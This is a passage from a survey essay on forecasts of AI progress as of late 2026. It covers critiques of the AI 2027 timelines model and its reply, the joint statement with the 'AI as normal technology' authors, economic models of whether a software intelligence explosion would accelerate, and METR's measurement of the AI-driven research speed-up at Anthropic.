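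One of the team's two methods extended METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. It started with 15-minute tasks at 80% reliability and a doubling time of 4.5 months. On one curve, to which the team gave about 40% of the probability, every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

which never exceeds 45 months, however large n is. The curve therefore reaches infinitely long tasks in under four years from any starting point. A Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the single most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

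titotal found further problems:

- The team's alternative, an "exponential" curve, also accelerated, because the model added a growing speed-up from AI help to every curve.
- Run backwards, the model implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had put the actual gain from AI help at 3 to 30%.
- The write-up of the second method, which the team preferred, described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. The code ignored the fit and used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.
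- A graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared as the forecast did not come from the model.

To show how little the data constrain the forecast, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's 11 data points. Depending on the curve, the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from mid-2026 to never.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the team blamed a bug for most of the trouble with running the model backwards and said they liked the section with the six curves. They paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. With Lifland's settings, correcting the faults the two had found and a few smaller ones moved the median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

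They still defended the accelerating curve and said they should have trusted it more. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. They also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on the same planning skills, so the step from a thousand years to two thousand should be easier than the step from one minute to two. This gives a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but the forecast depends on it bending at task lengths somewhere between minutes and months. The team had admitted in its original write-up that the argument might not apply in that range.

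titotal objected most to people making life decisions based on such a model. The team answered that nobody can avoid assuming something about dates. Someone who enrols in law school without thinking about AI is in effect betting that it will not transform the profession soon. That is a fair point, but it supports having a forecast more than it supports this one. titotal recommended plans that would still work if AI developed very differently than expected, and the team agreed.

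### The scenario's record at the end of 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before then.

Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. They judged the leading company's real lead to be two months at most, compared with three to nine months in the story. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%.

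These percentages depend on the averaging method. Giving each of the 15 predictions equal weight would have produced 75% in February, but seven of them were about computing power. The percentages also depend on whether the mistaken graph is the baseline for task length. Task length had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph.

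The story also has markers for the end of 2026:

- **Revenue.** The leading company earns $55 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July, so the larger of them has almost certainly reached this.
- **Valuation.** The leading company is worth $2.5 trillion. A comment on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, defends the grading and puts valuation roughly on track.
- **Task length.** AI completes three-week coding tasks 80% of the time. It could do three-hour tasks in April. At the recent rate of a doubling every three to four months, that would grow to between 12 and 19 hours by December, far short of three working weeks.
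- **Research speed.** AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI was speeding up the company's progress about 1.7 times, and calculated that this was five months ahead of the story.

The last of these changed the authors' minds. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. By 10 November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. However, METR's estimate covers one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up, from all causes, was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

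The dates had already moved back and forth. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because newer models had kept up the fast trend. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought coding automation required from three years to one year, because one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him so much. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite task length would be enough, which is close to titotal's complaint.

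FutureSearch, a company whose forecasters had worked with the team and expected slower progress, noticed that the authors drifted towards its view during 2025 and "snapped back" in early 2026. It is good practice to update a forecast publicly as evidence comes in, but if a median moves by years and then returns within 18 months, the model behind it probably wasn't constraining the answer very much.

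### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and people changing how they work to benefit from those products, each of which happens at its own speed. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. An AI company can speed up invention, but hospitals, courts and banks decide how quickly to rely on its products, and they have good reasons to be slow in risky settings.

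The limits on AI's effects are therefore mostly external. A better algorithm does not shorten a safety trial or supply data that only real-world use can produce. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise did not expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because improving a system's technical design would not remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as they did thousands of years ago, but vastly more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. In their view, whether AI becomes powerful depends on what people allow it to control, and people who use AI gain power as well. They expect much of human work to become supervising AI.

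The thesis is strongest for fields such as medicine, where AI has to work through institutions that its makers do not run. It is weaker for AI research, because a company that invents a better research assistant can start using it the same day, without persuading an outside customer or regulator. Experiments still take computing power and time, but those are different obstacles from the ones that delayed electric factories. The distinction between power and intelligence is also less reassuring if people willingly give AI control because it is useful.

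In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also explained why a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find.

### From debates to a joint statement

Members of the two teams debated each other several times. Kokotajlo debated Kapoor and Narayanan separately, and Lifland debated Kapoor. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of the Lifland-Kapoor debate, Narayanan and Kapoor do not necessarily reject superintelligence, but they reject a fast takeoff that would produce it within a few years. They see no use in trying to picture the world further ahead than their essay does.

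AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* called the main disagreement "paradigmatic". The team expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations about its limits irrelevant. They said their strongest reply was everything they had written. Each side could therefore dismiss the other's best evidence, since studies of how slowly firms adopted electricity are of little use if AI enters this loop, which it won't do if the bottlenecks hold.

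In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, another author of *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington. With Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, and both teams rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

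The statement depends on the term "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything they do faster and cheaper.

| Both teams accepted | What remained |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | Whether that period will probably end within a decade |
| Strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal | Whether companies can build it in the lab, or only through long feedback from real-world use |
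| AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How large the gap is between test scores and practical usefulness |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then | Whether such flaws will last five to ten years or much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
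| Nobody has solved alignment, and it should not be the only defence | Whether other controls would work on superhuman AI |
| AI must not control critical systems | The *AI 2027* team might allow it later, given strong proof of safety |
| Companies should accept transparency rules and audits | Nothing stated |
| Governments need the expertise to follow AI | Nothing stated |
| Spreading AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing stated |
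| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether automating AI research would cause an explosion at all |

Both points are concessions. The first, from the AI 2027 team, implies that while AI automates only parts of research, the other parts will limit the overall pace, and progress will speed up "but not dramatically so". In the second, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. They also thought their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

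Both teams expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, a forecast that has already gone badly. Less than a year after they made it, AI had produced a computer-checked proof of a Millennium Prize problem. Agreement between opponents did not make the forecast reliable, though it may hold up better outside mathematics, since most of science is harder to check.

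### Where the two sides stood in November 2026

On the day the *AI 2027* team brought their forecast forward to 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor announced a research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. They criticise many AI executives for attending only to the potential, along with some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Others attend only to the obstacles and want to keep existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

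Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. One camp expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and the other answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but also ask whether people could make drug testing faster. If reformers remove such bottlenecks, AI's effects will arrive sooner, and the future will look a little more like the one the *AI 2027* team expects.

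Narayanan and Kapoor also pay more attention to recursive self-improvement than before. In 2025 they explained that they did not discuss it much because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence. Measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement is now the first question on STABL's research agenda. They still doubt the usual forecasts because they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. Their first tests of AI agents on open-ended research support this view.

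The *AI 2027* team has corrected its model and moved its forecast dates both earlier and later, but still expects automated research to overcome the obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor now treat self-improvement as something to measure, and expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has effects.

Twelve days later, Williams described a position close to theirs, which he called "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible skeptics doubt that self-improvement, superintelligence and a transformed world will all arrive within a few years. But they do not dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, deny that AI can do things it already does, or confidently predict that progress will soon stop. Williams broadly shares their doubts and counts Narayanan among these skeptics. He thinks none of their arguments is decisive, though,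 so they must accept that their opponents might be right, and governments should take that possibility seriously.

Williams's claim that the believers are right about the direction is easier to accept than it sounds, because "direction" covers a very wide range of futures. The claim would hold whether AI took over research in 2028 or in 2070, but the two cases would require very different policies. The two groups in the 2023 study also differed most clearly on speed. His argument works better as advice about preparation, since audits, outside expertise and whistleblower protection would be useful in either case.

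### What the date and the joint text each did

Because *AI 2027* contained dates and numbers, an outsider could download the code and find mistakes that "hundreds" of reviewers had apparently missed. Outsiders can also check its predictions. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* gives each one its own page, with evidence for and against it and a note on what would change its status. *AI as Normal Technology* is harder to check. According to a comment under *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan offered one test in an interview, saying he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Companies now sell assistants that are meant to do this, so whether the test has been met may depend on how reliable an assistant has to be.

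A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes 20 independent claims and each is 80% likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 1%. Grading the pace of progress, as Lifland and Kokotajlo do, is therefore fairer than counting failures. But it also makes the scenario hard to refute, because a prediction that misses its date can always be counted as late. The title also names a year earlier than any of its authors' medians, so people who remember only the title may judge them by a date they thought was probably too early.

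The joint statement let each team approve the description of its own view. It also showed that the two teams had found no good bet because they expected much the same from the next few years. But a text that everyone has to approve tends to be cautious. For example, the teams wrote that it was "possible" that AI would soon master the existing tests, a claim that no result could have contradicted.

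A reader commenting on the statement asked which observations in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The teams had promised to work on measures that would distinguish their two predicted futures. The statement's first point already included a candidate, the prediction that partly automated research would not speed up progress dramatically, but the teams never put a number on "dramatically". When METR estimated a year later that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, readers could not tell from the statement whether that counted as dramatic.

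## Economic models of a software intelligence explosion, 2025 to 2026

The *AI 2027* team and their critics had left open whether automated AI research would keep accelerating or fade. Between March 2025 and September 2026, several groups of economists and AI researchers tried to answer this question with equations and data. Most of them studied a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms, data and code while the number of chips stays the same. They held the number of chips fixed because new factories take years to build, whereas a company can use a better model for research as soon as it has one. Slow chip production therefore wouldn't prevent an explosion if better software were enough to cause it.

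### The condition for acceleration

The models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research improves technology. For AI software it reads

dA/dt = c × A^(1−b) × L^k

A is the level of software, on a scale where doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI workers on the same chips. L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The number b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the subject of Thorstad's main argument. If b is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep software growing exponentially, and the larger b is, the faster that growth fades. The number k measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. If k is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If k is below 1, they get in each other's way or duplicate some of the work.

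While people do the research, L does not depend on A. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of workers, so L is proportional to A. Replacing L with A and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(k−b)

The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if k is larger than b. Economists call the ratio k/b the returns to research effort, or r, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. When r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. When k is 1, solving the equation shows that A is proportional to the total research ever done, raised to the power r, so each doubling of that total doubles software r times.

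Suppose k is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That is 0.89 times as long at r = 1.2 and 1.35 times as long at r = 0.7.

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 59 |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 24 |

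At r = 1.2, an endless series of doublings would take only 55 months in total. Software can't become infinitely good in that time, so the equation must stop holding before then.

Software can improve quickly even when r is below 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a case where automating AI research cuts software's first doubling to a month. At r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They roughly estimate that AI as a whole was already improving about that fast, with the help of more and better chips.

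An r slightly above 1 doesn't guarantee a sudden explosion either. In the example with r = 1.2, progress becomes ten times as fast only after about 20 doublings, which take four years and make software a million times as good. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, but its speed also depends on k, how long the first doubling takes and how much room for improvement is left.

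### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation because it also relates past progress to past effort. If software and the research workforce have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of the workforce. Eth and Davidson cite a finding that the median class of algorithms became 28% more efficient a year on large problems. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, so r is about 4. They warn that this figure should be treated especially cautiously.

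The research group Epoch AI made more careful estimates. It found that the computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. It measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. The table lists Epoch's figures, the rough estimate for algorithms in general, and later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

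| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Three fields of AI research (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.2 to 1.9 |

Most of these estimates of r are above 1, and Thorstad's own numbers for Moore's law imply an r of about 5 for chips. But the ranges are wide. Epoch's range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Only one of Ho and Whitfill's three 90% ranges lies entirely above 1, and the lowest starts at 0.4.

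Eth and Davidson raised their best guess for r to between 1 and 4, because the studies leave out most new abilities and some improvements made after the main training run. They thought that including either might double r. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the supply of chips would no longer be growing. Both adjustments are judgments, and each is big enough to move an estimate across 1.

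Chan and colleagues, among them Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how fast progress might accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, k is 1.40 and b is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months. AI would then be improving more than ten times as fast as it is now.

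This calculation uses an unusually high k of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that k is at most 1, and most versions of the model rule out higher values. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17 if k is 1, and more than three and a half years if k is 0.5. Progress still accelerates in both cases, but the estimate of "about 1.5 years" depends on the high k.

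The calculation is cautious in another respect, because it starts from today's pace and ignores the jump in the workforce when AI takes over research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divided the 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) that the chips can generate in a day by the half a million that a model generated while doing a day's worth of research. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, so if k were 1, replacing them with AI equivalent to 20 million would immediately make progress thousands of times faster.

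Nobody in this debate expects research to speed up that much. Eth and Davidson guessed that the doubling time would fall from about six months to one or two. If a thousandfold increase in labour makes research only six times as fast, then either k is about 0.26, which would also make the later acceleration much more gradual, or something besides labour is holding research back.

Chan and colleagues list further reasons to distrust the estimates. The studies measure how much compute it takes to train a model, while the number of AI workers depends on how much it takes to run one. OpenAI found that training and running efficiency improved at nearly the same rate in image recognition, but nobody knows whether r is the same for both. Counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort. Economists have also tested these equations mainly on technologies that improve by a few percent a year.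 Some errors could make the estimates of r too low, for example if one brilliant AI researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could.

Finally, r has to fall as software approaches its physical limits. Eth and Davidson think those limits are far away. They estimate that a human brain does about 10²⁴ operations while growing up, whereas the largest training runs of early 2025 used nearly 10²⁶. Software that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore need about 100 times fewer operations. The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues describe requires software about 360 times better, which is more improvement than this comparison shows to be possible. However, training runs have grown since early 2025, and brains are probably not the most efficient learners possible.

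### Can more researchers make up for fixed chips?

AI researchers use a lot of computing power to test their ideas. If every idea needs a large experiment, millions of AI workers could be waiting for the same chips. The compute objection is that this bottleneck would stop a software intelligence explosion even if r looks high enough.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. In a formula that gives labour and computing power equal weight, research effort is 1 when both inputs are 1. If σ is 0.5, multiplying labour alone by 100 raises research effort only to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. If σ is 2, the same increase in labour raises research effort to about 30, and adding more labour can raise it without limit. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

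Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this affects the feedback loop. If labour and computing power are substitutes, the condition is still r > 1. If σ is 1, the condition is stricter, and with equal weights r has to be above 2. If labour and computing power are complements, research effort hits a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion by themselves.

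Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how companies responded to prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a 1% fall in its relative price leads companies to use over 1% more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations.

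The first version of the analysis measured raw computing power and estimated σ at 2.58, which means researchers and computing power could easily substitute for each other. The second version instead measured the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments contributes nothing.

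The two versions give different results because a calculation has become cheaper while a large experiment has become more expensive. Suppose wages double, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, and the largest training runs use a thousand times as many calculations. Relative to labour, computing power is then 20 times cheaper, but a full-size experiment is 50 times more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power over the period. This means they were replacing labour with computing power if its price fell, or paying more for computing power they couldn't do without if its price rose.

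Small experiments can reveal something about large models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's economic model, because it multiplies the number of useful experiments only once. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Eth and Davidson suggest they might do that by choosing tests more carefully, catching bugs beforehand and stopping a run once the result is clear.

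The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of full-size experiments, which they say could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is based on better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer so much. The assumed ratio may also be wrong, since a later estimate suggests that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. That would not matter if the true ratio stayed the same from year to year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

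Compute also affects the estimates of r. Researchers made their discoveries while computing power was growing, and some of those discoveries, such as the transformer, bring big gains in large training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. With a fixed stock of chips, similar discoveries might help much less, which would make the true r lower than the historical one. Still, developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models, and might look for other kinds if chips stopped improving.

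### Data, stubborn tasks and training time

Data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the amount of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning lets models produce their own training data. The same is true of much AI research, since an AI can change a program and quickly test whether it runs better. Biology requires experiments on living things, so progress there may depend on slower and more expensive data.

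Some tasks may also resist automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) how this could turn an explosion into a short spurt, with progress surging while AI improves the parts of training it is good at, then stalling on the rest. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and think its abilities might accelerate in those areas but not in general. Narayanan and Kapoor's "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks would have this effect.

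In a 2026 paper on automated AI research, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek gave an analysis that makes accelerating progress look more likely. They allowed AI to improve chips as well as software and asked when the combined system would accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the method as building a matrix of how strongly each input affects the growth of every other. Progress accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the feedback loops, is above 1.

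For example, suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and chip progress by 0.3%, and a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.7% and software progress by 0.4%. Each feedback loop would fade on its own, because 0.8 and 0.7 are both below 1. Together they accelerate, because the matrix of all four effects has a largest eigenvalue of 1.1, which is above 1. Davidson and his co-authors found that automating both kinds of research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks resist automation. But they did not measure whether the real economy meets the conditions they derived, and an explosion that needs new chips would have to wait for factories.

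The equation for A also leaves out training time. It treats improvement as continuous, so that each small gain immediately speeds up the next, but a new model can't help with research until it has been trained. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord accounts for the time each round of improvement takes. He shows that growth can become singular, meaning that it reaches infinity by a certain date, only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date. Any finite number of finite improvements leaves software at a finite level, however large the improvements are.

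For a singularity, the time per round therefore has to fall towards zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. Rounds that halve in length each time meet this condition, as in the first example about Good's argument. Very small gains per round can then be enough, provided that they add up without limit. If the rounds instead last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total length grows without limit, and there is no singularity even if every round improves AI by an enormous factor.

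Ord's point also applies to moderate speed-ups, in which software never becomes infinitely good. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the first three doublings take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. From the third doubling on, each would take less time than the longest training runs do now, so a company would have to get more than one doubling out of each run, make its runs much shorter, or keep improving a model without retraining it from the start. Chan and colleagues mention the last two options but say it is unclear how far either could go.

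Ord expects growth to speed up as AI replaces slow human work, then to settle into a faster but steady exponential once the rounds of improvement can't get any shorter, and finally to level off. He thinks even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. He also warns that measuring returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. An r of 1.4 today is some evidence that progress would accelerate after automation, but little evidence of how long the acceleration would last.

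He adds that these models mostly describe an explosion in the number of AI workers, because they define A as efficiency. The workers could also use their time to make AI more intelligent, so the models may understate what would happen. But even a vast number of AI workers might be unable to do something that none of them can do alone.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

In September 2026, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop was roughly 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. He argued that companies have kept up the pace of progress by spending exponentially more, so better AI may be needed just to maintain that pace. His chart of the loop's strength links to a model from the Elasticity Institute, the group of economists that produced Cunningham and colleagues' paper. The economists' own calculation puts the loop much closer to the threshold for sustaining itself.

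In their model, progress accelerates by itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1. The first is the return to research, which is like r but counts computing power as well as labour. They set it to 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had been roughly tripling every year. The second is how much better algorithms improve AI's abilities, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They put this number at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The third is how much each extra point adds to research effort, which must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

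To see how close AI was to this, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and found a difference of 16 points. Studies from around the time of the older model had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. By this estimate, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs, a shortfall of a factor of 1.7 rather than 5 to 10.

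The difference most likely comes from the second number, since Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for it. They think the engineers' fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that is a gain of 2 to 4% per point, which makes the loop 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the second number from spending. Their method multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3, which reflects the value of better workers relative to more workers. If the spending share is a tenth, each point adds 1.5 to 3%, and the loop is between 5 and 10 times too weak. This matches Naam's range almost exactly, so a low share of spending on AI workers may explain why he differs from the others.

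If so, his estimate could soon be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research computing power devoted to coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If companies spent half their research money on running AI workers, the loop would have at least about half the strength it needs to sustain itself, and almost enough at the upper end of the range.

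Eth and Davidson avoid the problem by starting from full automation, as do Chan and colleagues. They assume that doubling A doubles research effort, so the second and third numbers multiply to 1 and only r remains. The 9% estimate describes research in which people still do much of the work and can delay it. A weak loop now does not rule out a strong one later, but it is also not evidence that full automation will happen.

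The conclusion Cunningham and colleagues draw from their calculation is also easy to overturn. The 9% is an average, and if the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, each of those points added about 19%, which is above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs were still only tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. However, the engineers were reporting how much faster they did their own work, and research as a whole speeds up by less if it also has to wait for chips.

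Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay on his blog, replied mildly. He called himself agnostic, said that the case relied on many assumptions, and expected AI to look "godlike" by 2040 with or without an explosion. Chan and colleagues were not answering Naam, but like him they used work by Cunningham and colleagues, which they cite for the claim that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seemed to be getting stronger, and they didn't rule out that it would cross the threshold soon. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed came in November, too late for any of these papers to use.

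### What companies could measure

These papers are less independent than they look because the same people worked on several of them. Whitfill helped produce the estimates of r that Chan and colleagues use, the study of the compute bottleneck, and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. Davidson co-wrote the 2025 report with Eth, the 2026 paper on chips and software, and the paper by Chan and colleagues. But this small group has published results that support each side, which Hanson, Yudkowsky and Chollet rarely did when they argued from examples.

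A shared equation also makes it easier to see what people disagree about. In 2013 Yudkowsky could say only that an explosion depends on the returns to reinvested thinking. With an equation, readers can look for the input that produces Naam's factor of 5 to 10. But people may pay more attention to the inputs than to whether the equation fits at all. Ord's objection applies to every estimate of r in the table, and better data on r would not resolve it.

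Better data could settle some of the other questions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing power and compare their progress. This experiment would be cheaper with AI workers instead of people. A company could spend even less by asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff alone brought most of the gain from doubling both, the compute objection would look much weaker, at least for increases of that size.

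The companies could also publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI workers, since Naam and the others probably disagree about that split. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports. Until then, outsiders have to piece the figures together from financial statements, job advertisements and press reports, as Whitfill and Wu did.

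## The measured speed-up at Anthropic in 2026 and how each side read it

In the autumn of 2026, METR saw the kind of company data that economists had been trying to piece together from job advertisements and press reports. Its researchers spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the current speed-up was due to AI.

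### What METR measured

The team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and put in the hours of about two and a half full-time staff, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on the AI news site Bot Mutiny. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

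Anthropic's main public measure was AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brought about as much progress as two years had before.

The estimate depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said that lower figure could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall judgment, that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, also drew on evidence it could not publish. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. The judgment covers only well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how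 closely performance on those tasks tracks real-world usefulness.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. If overall speed had doubled, for example, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its original level. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

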